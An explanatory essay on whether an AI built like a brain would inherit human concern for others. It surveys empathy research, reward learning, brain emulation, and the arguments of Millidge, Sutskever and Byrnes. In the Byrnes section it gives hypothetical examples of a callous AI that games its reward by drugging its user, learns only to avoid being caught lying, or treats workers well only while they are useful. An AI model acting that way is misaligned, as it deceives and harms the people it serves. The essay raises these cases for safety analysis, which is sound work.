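# Would an AI built like a brain inherit human concern for others?

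## What "brain-like" and "prosocial motivation" mean

An AI system is brain-like if its design copies some feature of an animal brain, such as its wiring, signalling, way of learning or goals. Prosocial motivation is caring about another's welfare enough to give something up for it. Most humans have it towards at least some people, at least some of the time. AI safety researchers, who try to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, disagree about whether an AI that worked like a human brain would have it too.

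If concern for others comes with the brain's general learning machinery, then copying that machinery well is already a large part of making the resulting AI safe. But concern might instead depend on something separate, such as a few small inborn circuits or a body that can get hurt. An engineer could then copy the brain's intelligence without that part and build a very capable agent that understands people but doesn't care what happens to them. Early on, this agent might be hard to tell apart from one that does care.

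Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they also cooperate, grasp what others mean and mostly explore the world without wrecking it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might help make AI safe, therefore treats them as an attractive model. But humans also fight wars and favour their own family, party and race. A naive copy of the brain would reproduce those traits along with the good ones, so the roadmap recommends picking out the useful properties and copying only them. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and co-author of the roadmap, also cautions in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

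Large language models use an architecture that, according to Marblestone, owes little to the brain. If systems of that type reach general intelligence, we may learn little about AI safety from how the brain forms motives. The question matters if some future AI is brain-like in a sense that is relevant to motives, and "brain-like" has several senses.

### Sharing a feeling, reading it, caring about it

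A girl shuts her fingers in a car door on a busy street. One bystander winces and feels a twinge in his own hand. Psychologists call this affect sharing, which means having a feeling similar to someone else's because you perceive or imagine theirs. A woman nearby works out that the girl is more frightened than hurt and is looking for her father. This is mentalising, or working out what someone else thinks, wants or feels, with or without caring about it. An old man feels concern: he is sorry for the girl and hopes she will be all right. A commuter misses his train to find her father and a bag of ice, which shows that he has prosocial motivation.

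People use the word "empathy" for all of these, which is confusing because a person can have one without another. The man who winced may hurry off down the street, since leaving ends his discomfort as surely as helping would. A paramedic may feel very little and still work on the hand for an hour. A torturer has to be good at mentalising, because he needs to know what his victim dreads and how close the victim is to breaking.

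Briefly sharing someone's feeling doesn't guarantee kindness. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses the term "empathetic simulation" for representing someone else's feeling with one's own model of that feeling, whatever motive follows. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), he says the fast, involuntary version can lead to envy or schadenfreude as easily as sympathy, as when someone is hurt by a rival's happiness or enjoys their misery. In ordinary, sustained empathy, the observer's own feelings come to match the other person's, and Byrnes calls the result "inevitably prosocial". That seems too strong, because he allows in the same passage that the observer may respond by shutting the sufferer out, as happens in compassion fatigue.

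Machines can already recognise what a person feels without having any motive to help. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a chip that takes 18 microseconds to classify a person's emotional state from EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a review of the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI, raises the related concern that systems that model emotion or social cognition could be used to manipulate their users.

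An agent has prosocial motivation, in the sense used here, if the welfare of others is itself one of the things it wants. Helpful behaviour can have other motives. A shop assistant may be charming all day because the job pays, and stop when the shift ends. Similarly, an AI that helps people because helping gets it something else would look prosocial only as long as helping kept working.

### How a brain or a machine comes to value things

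In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, the reward function is the built-in rule that decides which events count as good or bad. For a thirsty mouse, juice on the tongue counts as good. The learned reward model is a learned predictor of how rewarding a situation is; some authors call it a value function. The reward prediction error is the gap between how things turned out and how the model expected them to turn out. In its simplest form:

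error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the learned model's estimate for a situation, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts the future. After each step, the system shifts V(now) by a small fraction of the error. For example, a tone might always come just before a drop of juice worth 1, with no discounting. On the first trial, every V is zero, so the juice is unexpected and the error is 1. After many trials, V(tone) is about 1, so the juice produces almost no error. The tone now produces the positive error because nothing predicted it. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error falls to about −1.

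Dopamine neurons behave much like this quantity, firing more when a reward is unexpected and less when an expected one fails to come. Mineault and colleagues count this match among the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience.

The reward function in the example contains nothing about tones. A learned reward model can come to value things that the built-in rule doesn't cover, as people learn to value money. It could also come to value someone else's experience because it resembles the agent's own, which we can call spillover. But this value could also be unlearned, since the error signal that builds up a value will reduce it again if nothing rewarding follows.

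The roadmap lists several ways real reward functions are more complicated than the textbook example of a drop of juice. The brain computes its rewards internally, and they come from many drives at once, including food, sleep, parental care and affection. Many rewards weaken once the drive is satisfied, as the reward from water does when thirst has gone. They also change with age and social setting. Birdsong is an intricate example. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song, then practises, and its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out closer to the memory than expected. The genome can't contain the tutor's particular song, so an inborn reward rule must use something the bird has learned. Marblestone recounts in Asterisk that these dopamine error signals go quiet when the bird sings to a potential mate.

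### Six regions

Studies of empathy and helping return to the same few parts of the brain.

| Region | Where it lies | Best known for |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior insula | The front of a patch of cortex hidden in the deep fold at the side of each hemisphere | Awareness of the body's state, including pain and disgust |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | The inner face of each hemisphere, curving around the front of the fibres that join the two halves | The unpleasantness of pain, noticing errors, weighing effort |
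| Amygdala | Deep in each temporal lobe, roughly behind the temple | Learning which things are threatening or otherwise important |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | The lower middle of the frontal lobes, above and between the eyes | Judging how much an option is worth |
| Hypothalamus | The base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland | Hunger, thirst, temperature, hormones, sexual and parental behaviour |
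| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord | Breathing, arousal, reflexes; its upper part holds many dopamine neurons |

Byrnes divides this list between two subsystems. He assigns the hypothalamus and brainstem to a genetically specified "Steering Subsystem", which supplies inborn drives. He assigns the cortex and amygdala to a "Learning Subsystem", which learns from scratch within a lifetime and makes up, by his rough estimate, 96 per cent of the brain.

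### Four things "brain-like" can mean

#### Chips and spikes

Neuromorphic chips copy the way neurons signal. Each unit stays silent until its inputs reach a threshold, then sends a brief pulse, called a spike, to the units downstream. Engineers call a network of such units a spiking neural network. Most units are silent at any moment, so the hardware can skip a lot of work. The attraction is speed and low energy use, which is how Mihai Petrovici presents the field in The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026). The chips are now on the market. According to *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026), the Dresden company Sparxity has built 70,000 of its SpiNNaker2 chips, each with 152 processor cores, and has 12 racks in use.

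None of this bears on motives. A kind program and a ruthless one could run on the same rack.

Size alone doesn't help either. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran spiking networks on as many as 1,024 graphics processors with 225,000 neurons on each, or about 230 million in all. They project that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, on the European supercomputer JUPITER, which is about the scale of the human cortex. But the network in this scaling test was wired at random, with a fixed number of inputs to each neuron, so even with as many neurons as a person's cortex, it would have none of that person's traits.

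#### A learner like the cortex

A more ambitious approach is to copy how the cortex learns. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has a broadly similar structure throughout, which suggests to many neuroscientists that it is a general-purpose learner that starts out almost blank. An AI built this way would learn a world model, a picture of how things work and what leads to what. It would use a learned reward model to score imagined futures, then act on the plan with the best score.

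This plan omits the reward function. The designer has to write one, and the design doesn't require it to include anything about people. Most of the argument about inherited concern is about whether this kind of machine would come to care anyway, by spillover or some other route, if nobody wrote its reward function with caring in mind.

As of 2026, parts of a brain-like AI exist, but no complete system does. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system replayed past experience and learned from prediction errors, two ideas borrowed from neuroscience. Systems that plan with a learned world model now play games and control robots. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, found that AI lacked fully continuous learning, in which a system keeps updating its knowledge as a brain does. *NeuroAI and Beyond* observes that industry has good reason to keep optimising the current paradigm, so commercial pressure doesn't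 favour building a brain-like AI.

Ordinary neural networks that learn to recognise objects or predict words develop internal activity that partly matches recordings from the cortex, without being designed to. The match seems to have stopped improving, at least in vision. Mineault and colleagues plotted scores from Brain-Score, a benchmark of such matches, across nine visual datasets and found them flat over six years. A match is also weak evidence of brain-like motives, because networks with different objectives can match the brain equally well. In work that the roadmap cites, a network that learned to predict the next word and one that learned to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in people who knew no German and were listening to English podcasts.

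#### The learner with human-like drives

Byrnes's own proposal keeps the cortex-like learner and adds a reward function modelled on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers would work out the inborn drives behind human social and moral feeling, edit them and install the edited set in an AI. Byrnes doesn't particularly want machines that crave status, so a designer could leave out that drive, along with aggression. The design also leaves out most of the biology, on the bet that reproducing the logic of the drives is enough.

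Nobody has the list of drives yet. The social ones are among the least understood. The roadmap lists affection, parental care and social recognition as rewards whose workings remain obscure, while the circuits for food are fairly well mapped. It suggests three ways to find out more. Researchers could trace the wiring that feeds the dopamine neurons. They could infer rewards from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), though this is difficult because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Or they could rearrange the equation above to calculate the hidden reward, r = error − γV(next) + V(now), if dopamine recordings give the error and they can estimate V. In practice this calculation is far less clean, because different dopamine neurons carry different signals, and those signals shift with the animal's internal state. Marblestone thinks testing Byrnes's ideas would take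 brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years.

#### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for the right parts by copying all of them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, and an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model that has learned from someone's diary may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was gone. The difference matters for concern for others because a simulation of a kind person reproduces kind behaviour, while a faithful emulation would have whatever made the person kind. A faithful emulation of a cruel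 person would likewise have whatever made that person cruel.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that even a minimal brain emulation needs a complete and verified connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which), diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. No model of any animal scores well on all the dimensions they rated. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The highest share so far is about 80 per cent of the brain, in larval zebrafish, and much of that recording is too slow to detect single spikes.

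Brain mapping has advanced faster. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the count as 166,000 neurons. Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The largest human sample at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and as of the 2025 report people had fully checked 104 of its neurons. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

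A map isn't a working brain, either. It gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Mineault wrote the piece after videos of "fly brains" playing computer games had spread online, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the best-known attempt so far, a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections that drives a simulated body. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, then walks on and eats. But the team chose by hand how strongly certain neurons turn or speed up the body, and separate controllers that had learned to imitate real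 flies produce the walking. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, which anyone looking for a drive to care would want to see.

Lifelike behaviour can't make up for the gap. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm, an animal with no legs, to the simulated body of a fly, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very realistically. They call the result biologically meaningless, and meant it to show that a flexible enough network can learn to produce the right behaviour from the wrong brain. If engineers had trained any layer between an emulated human's brain and behaviour, considerate behaviour might likewise come from that layer rather than from the brain.

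In newer work on flies, researchers try to connect that layer to anatomy. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* on a model, shown in November, that links each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. When the researchers cued the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that in living flies making similar movements.

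The most detailed large brain model of any mammal is of the mouse. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It covers the whole cortex but nothing else, so it leaves out the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes would look for the mouse's social drives.

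## The view that concern for others comes with shared representations

Some researchers think concern for others grows out of the learning machinery, in which case the missing hypothalamus would matter less. A mind has to understand its own feelings and other people's, and the most efficient way to do both may be to use the same concepts for each. Whatever it has learned to feel about its own pain could then carry over to other people's pain, without anyone having added kindness as a separate part.

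### Roots in psychology

In 1903 the philosopher Theodor Lipps proposed that seeing an emotional gesture triggers the same emotion in the observer without any reasoning. In *Empathy* (2002), the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal developed this idea into a general theory, the perception-action model. In this model, when an animal pays attention to another's state, perceiving that state automatically activates the observer's own neural representations of it. These representations start the matching bodily responses, such as a racing heart, unless something inhibits them.

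The process needs a signal to start. Preston and de Waal mention a deaf chimpanzee at a zoo who took an intense interest in her infants but lost several in a row. She didn't respond to their soft distress calls, so she failed to notice when she was sitting on one or holding it the wrong way.

Simulation theory, from the philosophy of mind, is closely related to this view. It holds that people work out what someone else feels by using their own mind as a model of the other person's. The main rival account holds that people learn a theory of how minds work and apply it. Preston and de Waal saw no real conflict between simulation and their own model, though some versions of simulation are more deliberate than the automatic process they proposed.

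They also thought shared representations were efficient. A nervous system that uses the same representations for perceiving and acting on things needs less storage and processing, and it helps an animal duck when something flies at its head. In their view, this design evolved for such everyday reasons and was later used for empathy. The benefits of helping relatives, or those who will return the favour, were additional.

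But sharing a feeling doesn't determine what an animal does next. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could pull either of two chains for food. One chain delivered twice as much food but also gave another monkey an electric shock in plain view. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the chain that delivered less. One stopped pulling either chain for five days, and another for twelve.

Behavior that looks like a great sacrifice for a companion might be an attempt to avoid an unpleasant sight, as de Waal (2008) concedes in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*. He separates sympathetic concern, which is directed at the other animal, from personal distress, which an animal tries to relieve in itself. When an infant rhesus monkey screams after a punishment, other infants may embrace it or even pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves. De Waal thinks real concern also requires an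 animal to distinguish its own feelings from those it has picked up from others. If so, an animal that couldn't tell its own pain from another's would be worse at caring.

He still thinks shared feeling can motivate help, because it gives the helper an "emotional stake" in how the other is doing. Preston and de Waal had been more even-handed, arguing that the same mechanism could help an animal comfort a friend or punish a rival effectively.

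### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience, applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He calls the argument "pretty speculative". Its premise is that the brain receives only a few kinds of reward signal, while its world model can be in an enormous number of states. No animal can experience them all to learn which are good, so its learned reward model has to generalise from the situations it has been in to the rest, including those it only imagines when it plans.

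The second step is that a good world model compresses its input by finding concepts that apply in many places, which AI researchers call natural abstractions. "In pain" is plausibly one of them, because it helps predict what any injured creature will do. The internal code for "I am in pain" should then have a lot in common with the code for "she is in pain". Neuroscientists call such a common pattern a shared code.

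Spillover follows if the reward model treats similar codes alike. A toy version makes this easier to see. Suppose the world model describes each situation with two numbers: p is 1 if someone is in pain, and s is 1 if that someone is the agent. The learned reward model gives each number a weight and adds them up:

V = a·p + b·s

The agent has learned only from its own experiences, so s has always been 1. Its reward was 0 when it wasn't in pain, so b is 0, and −1 when it was, so a is −1. When it sees someone else get hurt, p is 1 and s is 0, so V is −1. This is as bad as the agent's own pain, although the reward function didn't include other people. If the world model had used one number for "my pain" and an unrelated one for "your pain", the agent would have had no reason to give the second any weight.

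Millidge calls the result "proto-empathy". He accepts that the reward model is technically making an error. Byrnes objects that further learning would correct that error.

An agent could avoid spillover by keeping separate concepts for what happens to itself and what happens to others. Millidge doubts that learning would produce such a world model, because it would be wasteful. He estimates that it would need at least twice the storage and twice the data. For example, after learning from its own hand what a burn is like, the agent would have to learn about burns again for other people's hands.

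This is a good argument for shared concepts, but a weaker one for shared value. The agent in the toy example already has to know who is in pain, or it couldn't tell whose hand to pull off the stove. To become entirely selfish, it could keep its one concept of pain and change the reward model to V = −p·s, which is −1 for its own pain and 0 for anyone else's. That change takes one multiplication and doesn't require a second copy of the world. A commenter on Millidge's post similarly argued that telling self from other is easy and that an agent has plenty of data to learn it from.

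The same reasoning leads Millidge to expect mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Researchers have often treated them as a special social adaptation. Millidge compares them to the units in an image-recognition network that respond to a cup wherever it appears in the picture. A mirror neuron would respond to grasping, whoever does it. He predicts that artificial agents will develop such units too if they learn a general world model in an environment with other agents.

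He then uses the theory to distinguish the kinds of empathy. He attributes prosocial motivation to the reward model, which he places mainly in the dopamine system and the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions. A different circuit, centred on the amygdala, made the man wince when the girl shut her fingers in the car door. This circuit constantly predicts whether the body is about to feel pain or need to flinch, and it responded to her injury as if it were a sign of his own. Affect sharing and the wish to help could therefore occur separately, though both would depend on codes shared between self and other.

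Mentalising doesn't require such an error. People's thoughts help to predict their actions, so any sufficiently powerful predictor should learn to track what people are thinking. Millidge's example is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent with unlimited computing power that can look up the value of any outcome instead of estimating it. AIXI would understand people very well but feel nothing for them. His argument about concern for others applies only to agents that have to learn what is rewarding from limited experience.

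### What the argument predicts

If spillover depends on overlap, it should increase with the amount of overlap. Suppose ten features of the code are active whenever the agent is in pain, and learning has given each a weight of −0.1. The pain of a creature that shares seven of those features would count as −0.7, and the pain of one that shares two would count as −0.2. Millidge predicts more empathy for similar beings. He points out that people empathise more with members of their own group, and that they empathise less with species whose lineages split from ours longer ago.

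He also predicts that empathy will occur throughout mammals and birds, since they all combine a general learner with older brain structures that generate rewards. Rodents become more sensitive to pain after watching another rodent get shocked, and rats will give up food if the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat. Dolphins and elephants appear to look after sick or injured companions, including unrelated ones.

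These facts also fit other theories. Preston and de Waal had already collected evidence that familiarity, similarity and past experience strengthen empathy in animals from rats to humans, and explained it with their own model. Natural selection would also favour animals that cared most about relatives and allies. De Waal's review traces this process back to parental care, because parents moved by their offspring's needs would have left more descendants than indifferent ones. An inborn drive to look after the young could then have spread to other relationships without any error in a reward model.

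Millidge also predicts that empathy may grow with the capacity of the world model and the reward model. This would be encouraging for AI, where capacity keeps growing. But he adds that a larger reward model may also draw finer distinctions, possibly including the one between self and other. The animal evidence is mixed too. Chimpanzees often put an arm around the loser of a fight, and de Waal reports that researchers who looked for such consolation in monkeys failed to find it. But dogs and cats tried to comfort family members who were pretending to cry or choke, much as one-year-old children did, so the difference doesn't seem to be a simple threshold in brainpower.

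To reconcile human cruelty with the theory that empathy arises by default, Millidge argues that the first empathic response is automatic but the brain can then suppress it. He cites a study of Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents that used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity. Both groups showed an early empathic response to people on either side of the conflict, but the response then weakened for the other side and grew for their own. He also says that researchers studying genocide typically find a long period of dehumanising propaganda beforehand, which would make sense if people had a natural empathic response to overcome. He explains psychopathy as a wider fault in learning from reward, with the lack of empathy as one result.

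The early response in the adolescents supports the idea that sharing comes first, but it doesn't show why, since an inborn social circuit could be just as fast. Also, a theory that allows for both the response and its suppression is compatible with almost any mixture of kindness and cruelty.

### A hook for further training

Millidge hopes that this effect can serve as a "natural hook", a small amount of caring that developers could find in a system and enlarge through further training. He doesn't offer it as a solution to AI safety, writing that empathy is "not a silver bullet", as the history of human warfare shows. In the comments he agrees with critics that strong optimisation against the effect would probably eliminate it.

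He suggests several ways to do this. Developers could choose the reward model's architecture or training data so that it generalises to human experience. They could edit the world model's internal codes so that those for humans are closer to those for the AI itself. Researchers have since tried something similar in self-other overlap training. Developers could also test the system during training to measure how far its empathy extends and to whom.

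An AI may not develop concern for others this way if it has no body, or one very different from ours. Millidge expects training on human text to give an AI a good understanding of human experience, but a system that runs across a data centre and can copy itself may have little experience of its own that resembles a broken leg. In the perception-action model, too, understanding another's feelings depends on having had feelings of one's own. Bownds (2017), in *Mammalian empathy*, quotes a later review by de Waal and Preston in which they describe the observer's representations as "personal, embodied" and expect empathy to become more accurate with the observer's experience. An AI might therefore know everything people have written about pain but have no negative value attached to its own experience that could extend to our pain.

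Even a successful transfer could produce the wrong motive. One commenter observed that thinking about how hamburger meat is made would put him off his burger, so he doesn't think about it. An AI that found human suffering unpleasant to represent might likewise learn to avoid thinking about it. Another commenter worried about which desire would carry over. If I model your love of chocolate with my own machinery, I may end up wanting to eat chocolate myself, which puts us in conflict if there is only one bar. The overlap makes me kinder only if I come to want *you* to have the chocolate.

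Millidge concedes that basic empathy is a substrate from which evolution or training can build antisocial feelings, such as schadenfreude, as well as prosocial ones. Which of these feelings an AI develops, "if any", will depend on its reward function and training data.

### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, made a similar argument on a podcast, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He mentioned mirror neurons and people's empathy for animals, which he thinks emerge because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves". He said brains do this because it is the most efficient way.

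He expects future AI to be sentient, meaning able to have experiences. If it modelled other sentient beings with the same circuit it used to model itself, it might care about all of them. He therefore says there is "a case to be made" that developers would find it easier to make an AI that cares about sentient life in general than one that cares only about humans.

Sutskever's argument is much shorter than Millidge's, and it lacks the step in which a reward model attaches value to the shared code. Without that step, using one circuit to model both itself and others helps an AI predict people but doesn't give it a reason to be nice to them. The argument also depends on AI being sentient, which Sutskever asserted without defending.

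Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, raised a different problem. If AIs are sentient and eventually number in the trillions, humans will be a tiny fraction of sentient life, and an AI that cares about all of it might not put humans first. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider, and he thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help. He also said that developers would still have to achieve this care in the AIs they build.

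Later in the interview he moved partway towards the opposing view. He feels strongly that evolution has "baked in" human social desires, such as wanting others to think well of us, but he finds it mysterious how. A gene can help wire a smell sensor to the dopamine neurons, but there is no sensor for social standing. He had considered whether the genome might mark a fixed location in the cortex and make the brain care about whatever fires there. He rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain to surgery still develop the usual regions in the remaining half.

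In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever told TIME (*Ilya Sutskever*) that parents' care for their babies proves that a more capable being can act in the interests of a less capable one, and asked, "How does this imprinting work?" The shared circuit looks like a partial answer, and the 2025 interview appears to be his latest public statement of that idea.

### Millidge's later emphasis

Millidge hasn't withdrawn his argument, but he now gives more weight to other sources of good values. His December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), is about how human values might survive among many competing AIs. Discussing it online as beren, he says competition can produce cooperation, though the cooperation needn't include humans.

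In an exchange with Byrnes, he argues that much of the morality that matters for AI safety comes from culture and explicit reasoning. He thinks people learn it as part of their world model and only later come to feel it. He would rather see the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, an Anthropic AI model, than by a randomly chosen human. He still wants researchers to work out how compassion and other social instincts work, because compassion would be valuable if an AI could extend it more widely than people do.

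His main evidence that culture matters is how little compassion people have shown without it. He writes that until the eighteenth century almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. That is too sweeping, since enslaved people objected, but the indifference of so many onlookers is a problem for his 2023 argument. The enslaved had human bodies and felt human pain, so the overlap in representations between them and the onlookers should have been about as large as it ever gets.

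## The view that it needs specific inborn reward circuits

Steven Byrnes has an explanation for those onlookers. He thinks the overlap between one's own pain and someone else's only lets the brain recognize what the other person feels. Wanting to help also requires inborn circuitry that turns this information into a reward or a penalty, and many things can keep that circuitry from switching on. An AI that copied only the cortex's way of learning would lack the circuitry, so Byrnes expects it to understand people very well but not care about them.

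### Callous by default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that a capable AI needs some way to find actions that work, since random actions would never build a successful company or a new science. It could imitate skilled humans, which is how he thinks language models get most of their abilities and some human decency. Or it could have goals and search for actions that achieve them. A brain-like learner would search, and a good search finds loopholes. An AI rewarded for making its user happy might drug the user, and one penalized for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught.

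An AI could understand people well without caring about them. Suppose a brain-like AI runs a warehouse and gets its reward from parcels shipped. It learns that tired packers drop things and that packers who feel appreciated stay in the job, so it schedules breaks and thanks people by name. It may be the best boss the packers have ever had, but once robots can do their work, it has no reason to keep treating them well.

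The warehouse example assumes that the packers' feelings never acquire a value of their own, which Millidge disputes. Byrnes replies, using tofu and feta as an example, that a learner soon notices when a resemblance doesn't predict reward and stops valuing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had made an evolutionary argument for a similar conclusion in his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He used "empathy" for predicting another mind by imagining one's own brain in its place, and "sympathy" for hurting when someone else hurts. Any social animal benefits from predicting others better, but he thought sympathy came from the particular circumstances of our ancestors, who had children to raise and allies to keep, so a mind with a different history might lack it. His usual example is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. It would predict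 people as well as it could and cooperate with them whenever that led to more paperclips, but it would not care about their suffering.

Yudkowsky didn't try to work out how a brain produces sympathy, but Byrnes has been working on this question since 2019 and taught himself neuroscience largely to answer it. He sets out his answer in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), now in its third version.

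### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the striatum and cerebellum, starts with more or less random connections. The Steering Subsystem is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and one of its main jobs is to compute the brain's reward function. Marblestone endorses this division in Asterisk, where he says that the learning part can learn almost anything and the steering part determines what it has to learn.

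A small steering circuit can have many effects, as the one for hunger does. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes active when the body is short of food. It makes the animal feel hungry, makes food rewarding, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. A neighbouring group is active when the animal is full, and each group inhibits the other. Byrnes expects social drives to have similar circuits, and rodent experiments have already linked some social behaviour to small groups of hypothalamic neurons.

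He also argues from everyday life, using the desire for admiration as his example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Children crave it from a very young age, often when it does them no obvious good. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do far more for their careers. People also vary a lot in how much they want admiration, which he thinks suits an inborn drive better than a learned strategy. The variation is weak evidence, because people vary in their learned tastes too. The early craving is better evidence, although even a two-year-old could have learned it from two years of depending on adults' goodwill.

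### The symbol grounding problem

A hunger circuit can respond to hormones in the blood, but no hormone signals an insult. Suppose Rita, an acquaintance, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you're stupid, and it stings at once. Everything you know about Rita, politics and the way people hint at things is in the cortex, in a form Byrnes compares to a vast table of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Each brain builds its own table from experience, so the genome can't specify a wire from the entry for Rita's insult to a circuit for hurt pride. A learning algorithm can't simply find the connection either, because it needs some signal that marks the right answers.

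An inborn circuit has to react to learned concepts without any access to what they mean, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. Sutskever got stuck on the same problem when he wondered how genes could make people care about social standing. Byrnes concedes that if it had no solution, he would have to abandon his whole picture of the brain.

Newly hatched geese show what a solution might look like. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The object is usually its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector responds to anything vaguely mother-like and, during those hours, trains a more discerning learned circuit on whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently. The gosling's inborn circuits now receive a signal that means "mother",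 although no gene specified what she looks like. Byrnes presents this as a practice exercise and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature closely, but his account of human feelings relies on the same mechanism, in which a crude inborn circuit trains a learned one only at the right moments.

### How one brain might read another's feelings

The mechanism begins with inborn detectors. Almost all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else, by mating, fighting or huddling with them, so they must have some inborn way of detecting one another. Byrnes thinks the detectors in humans respond to faces, ways of walking, voices and touch. They work on simple patterns and make mistakes. When one fires, it triggers what he calls the "social attention reflex", a quick, involuntary shift of attention towards the other person.

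Thinking about an absent friend can set off the social attention reflex because of what Byrnes calls short-term predictors, small learned circuits that predict what an inborn circuit is about to do. For example, when a large spider scuttles past, the brainstem produces a jolt of alarm, and a predictor learns which patterns in the cortex came with the jolt. Later, if somebody says there's a spider behind you, the predictor's output alone can set off the alarm.

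Some predictors deal with feelings, and these need careful training. The cortex learns concepts for the body's states, such as pain or a racing heart. While a woman called Nadia pays attention to her own body, the active concept has to fit what her body is really doing. When she reads a novel with a furious hero, her concept of anger may become active while her own pulse stays steady. A predictor that went on learning while she read would come to associate the concept with the wrong state of the body. Byrnes therefore proposes that its learning rate drops to zero unless she is attending to her own body. In a simple version:

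output = w·x

change in w = η·g·(s − output)·x

Here x is how active her concept of pain is, s is the actual pain signal from her inborn circuits, and w is the strength of the connection between the concept and the predictor. The learning rate is η, and g is a gate that equals 1 while she attends to her own body and 0 otherwise. Every time she stubs a toe, x and s are both 1, so w settles at about 1. Learning has then connected the predictor to her concept of pain, one of many unlabelled patterns. Byrnes compares this to the linear probes that AI researchers use to find out what activity inside a neural network represents.

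Now her friend Tom slips on ice and cries out. The social attention reflex directs Nadia's attention to him and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Her concept of pain no longer has to match her own state, so it can respond to what she sees and hears. She knows from experience that people who cry out like that are in pain, and this association partly activates the concept. If x is now 0.4, say, the predictor also outputs 0.4, even though nothing hurts her. Another gate, open only during the reflex, passes this signal to the Steering Subsystem as a sign that somebody else is in pain.

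Because g is 0 at that moment, w stays at 1. If the predictor had kept learning, with η at 0.1, this one glimpse would have reduced w by 0.016. After enough glimpses, it might have stopped responding to other people's pain.

Byrnes calls the read-out a "transient empathetic simulation", though he suspects that even this name overstates what happens. Nadia's idea of Tom only has to bring up her idea of pain at that moment. She doesn't have to take his point of view or feel anything in her own wrist. The channel can carry only feelings. If Tom were looking at a saxophone, her inborn circuits couldn't use that fact, because they have no concept of a saxophone.

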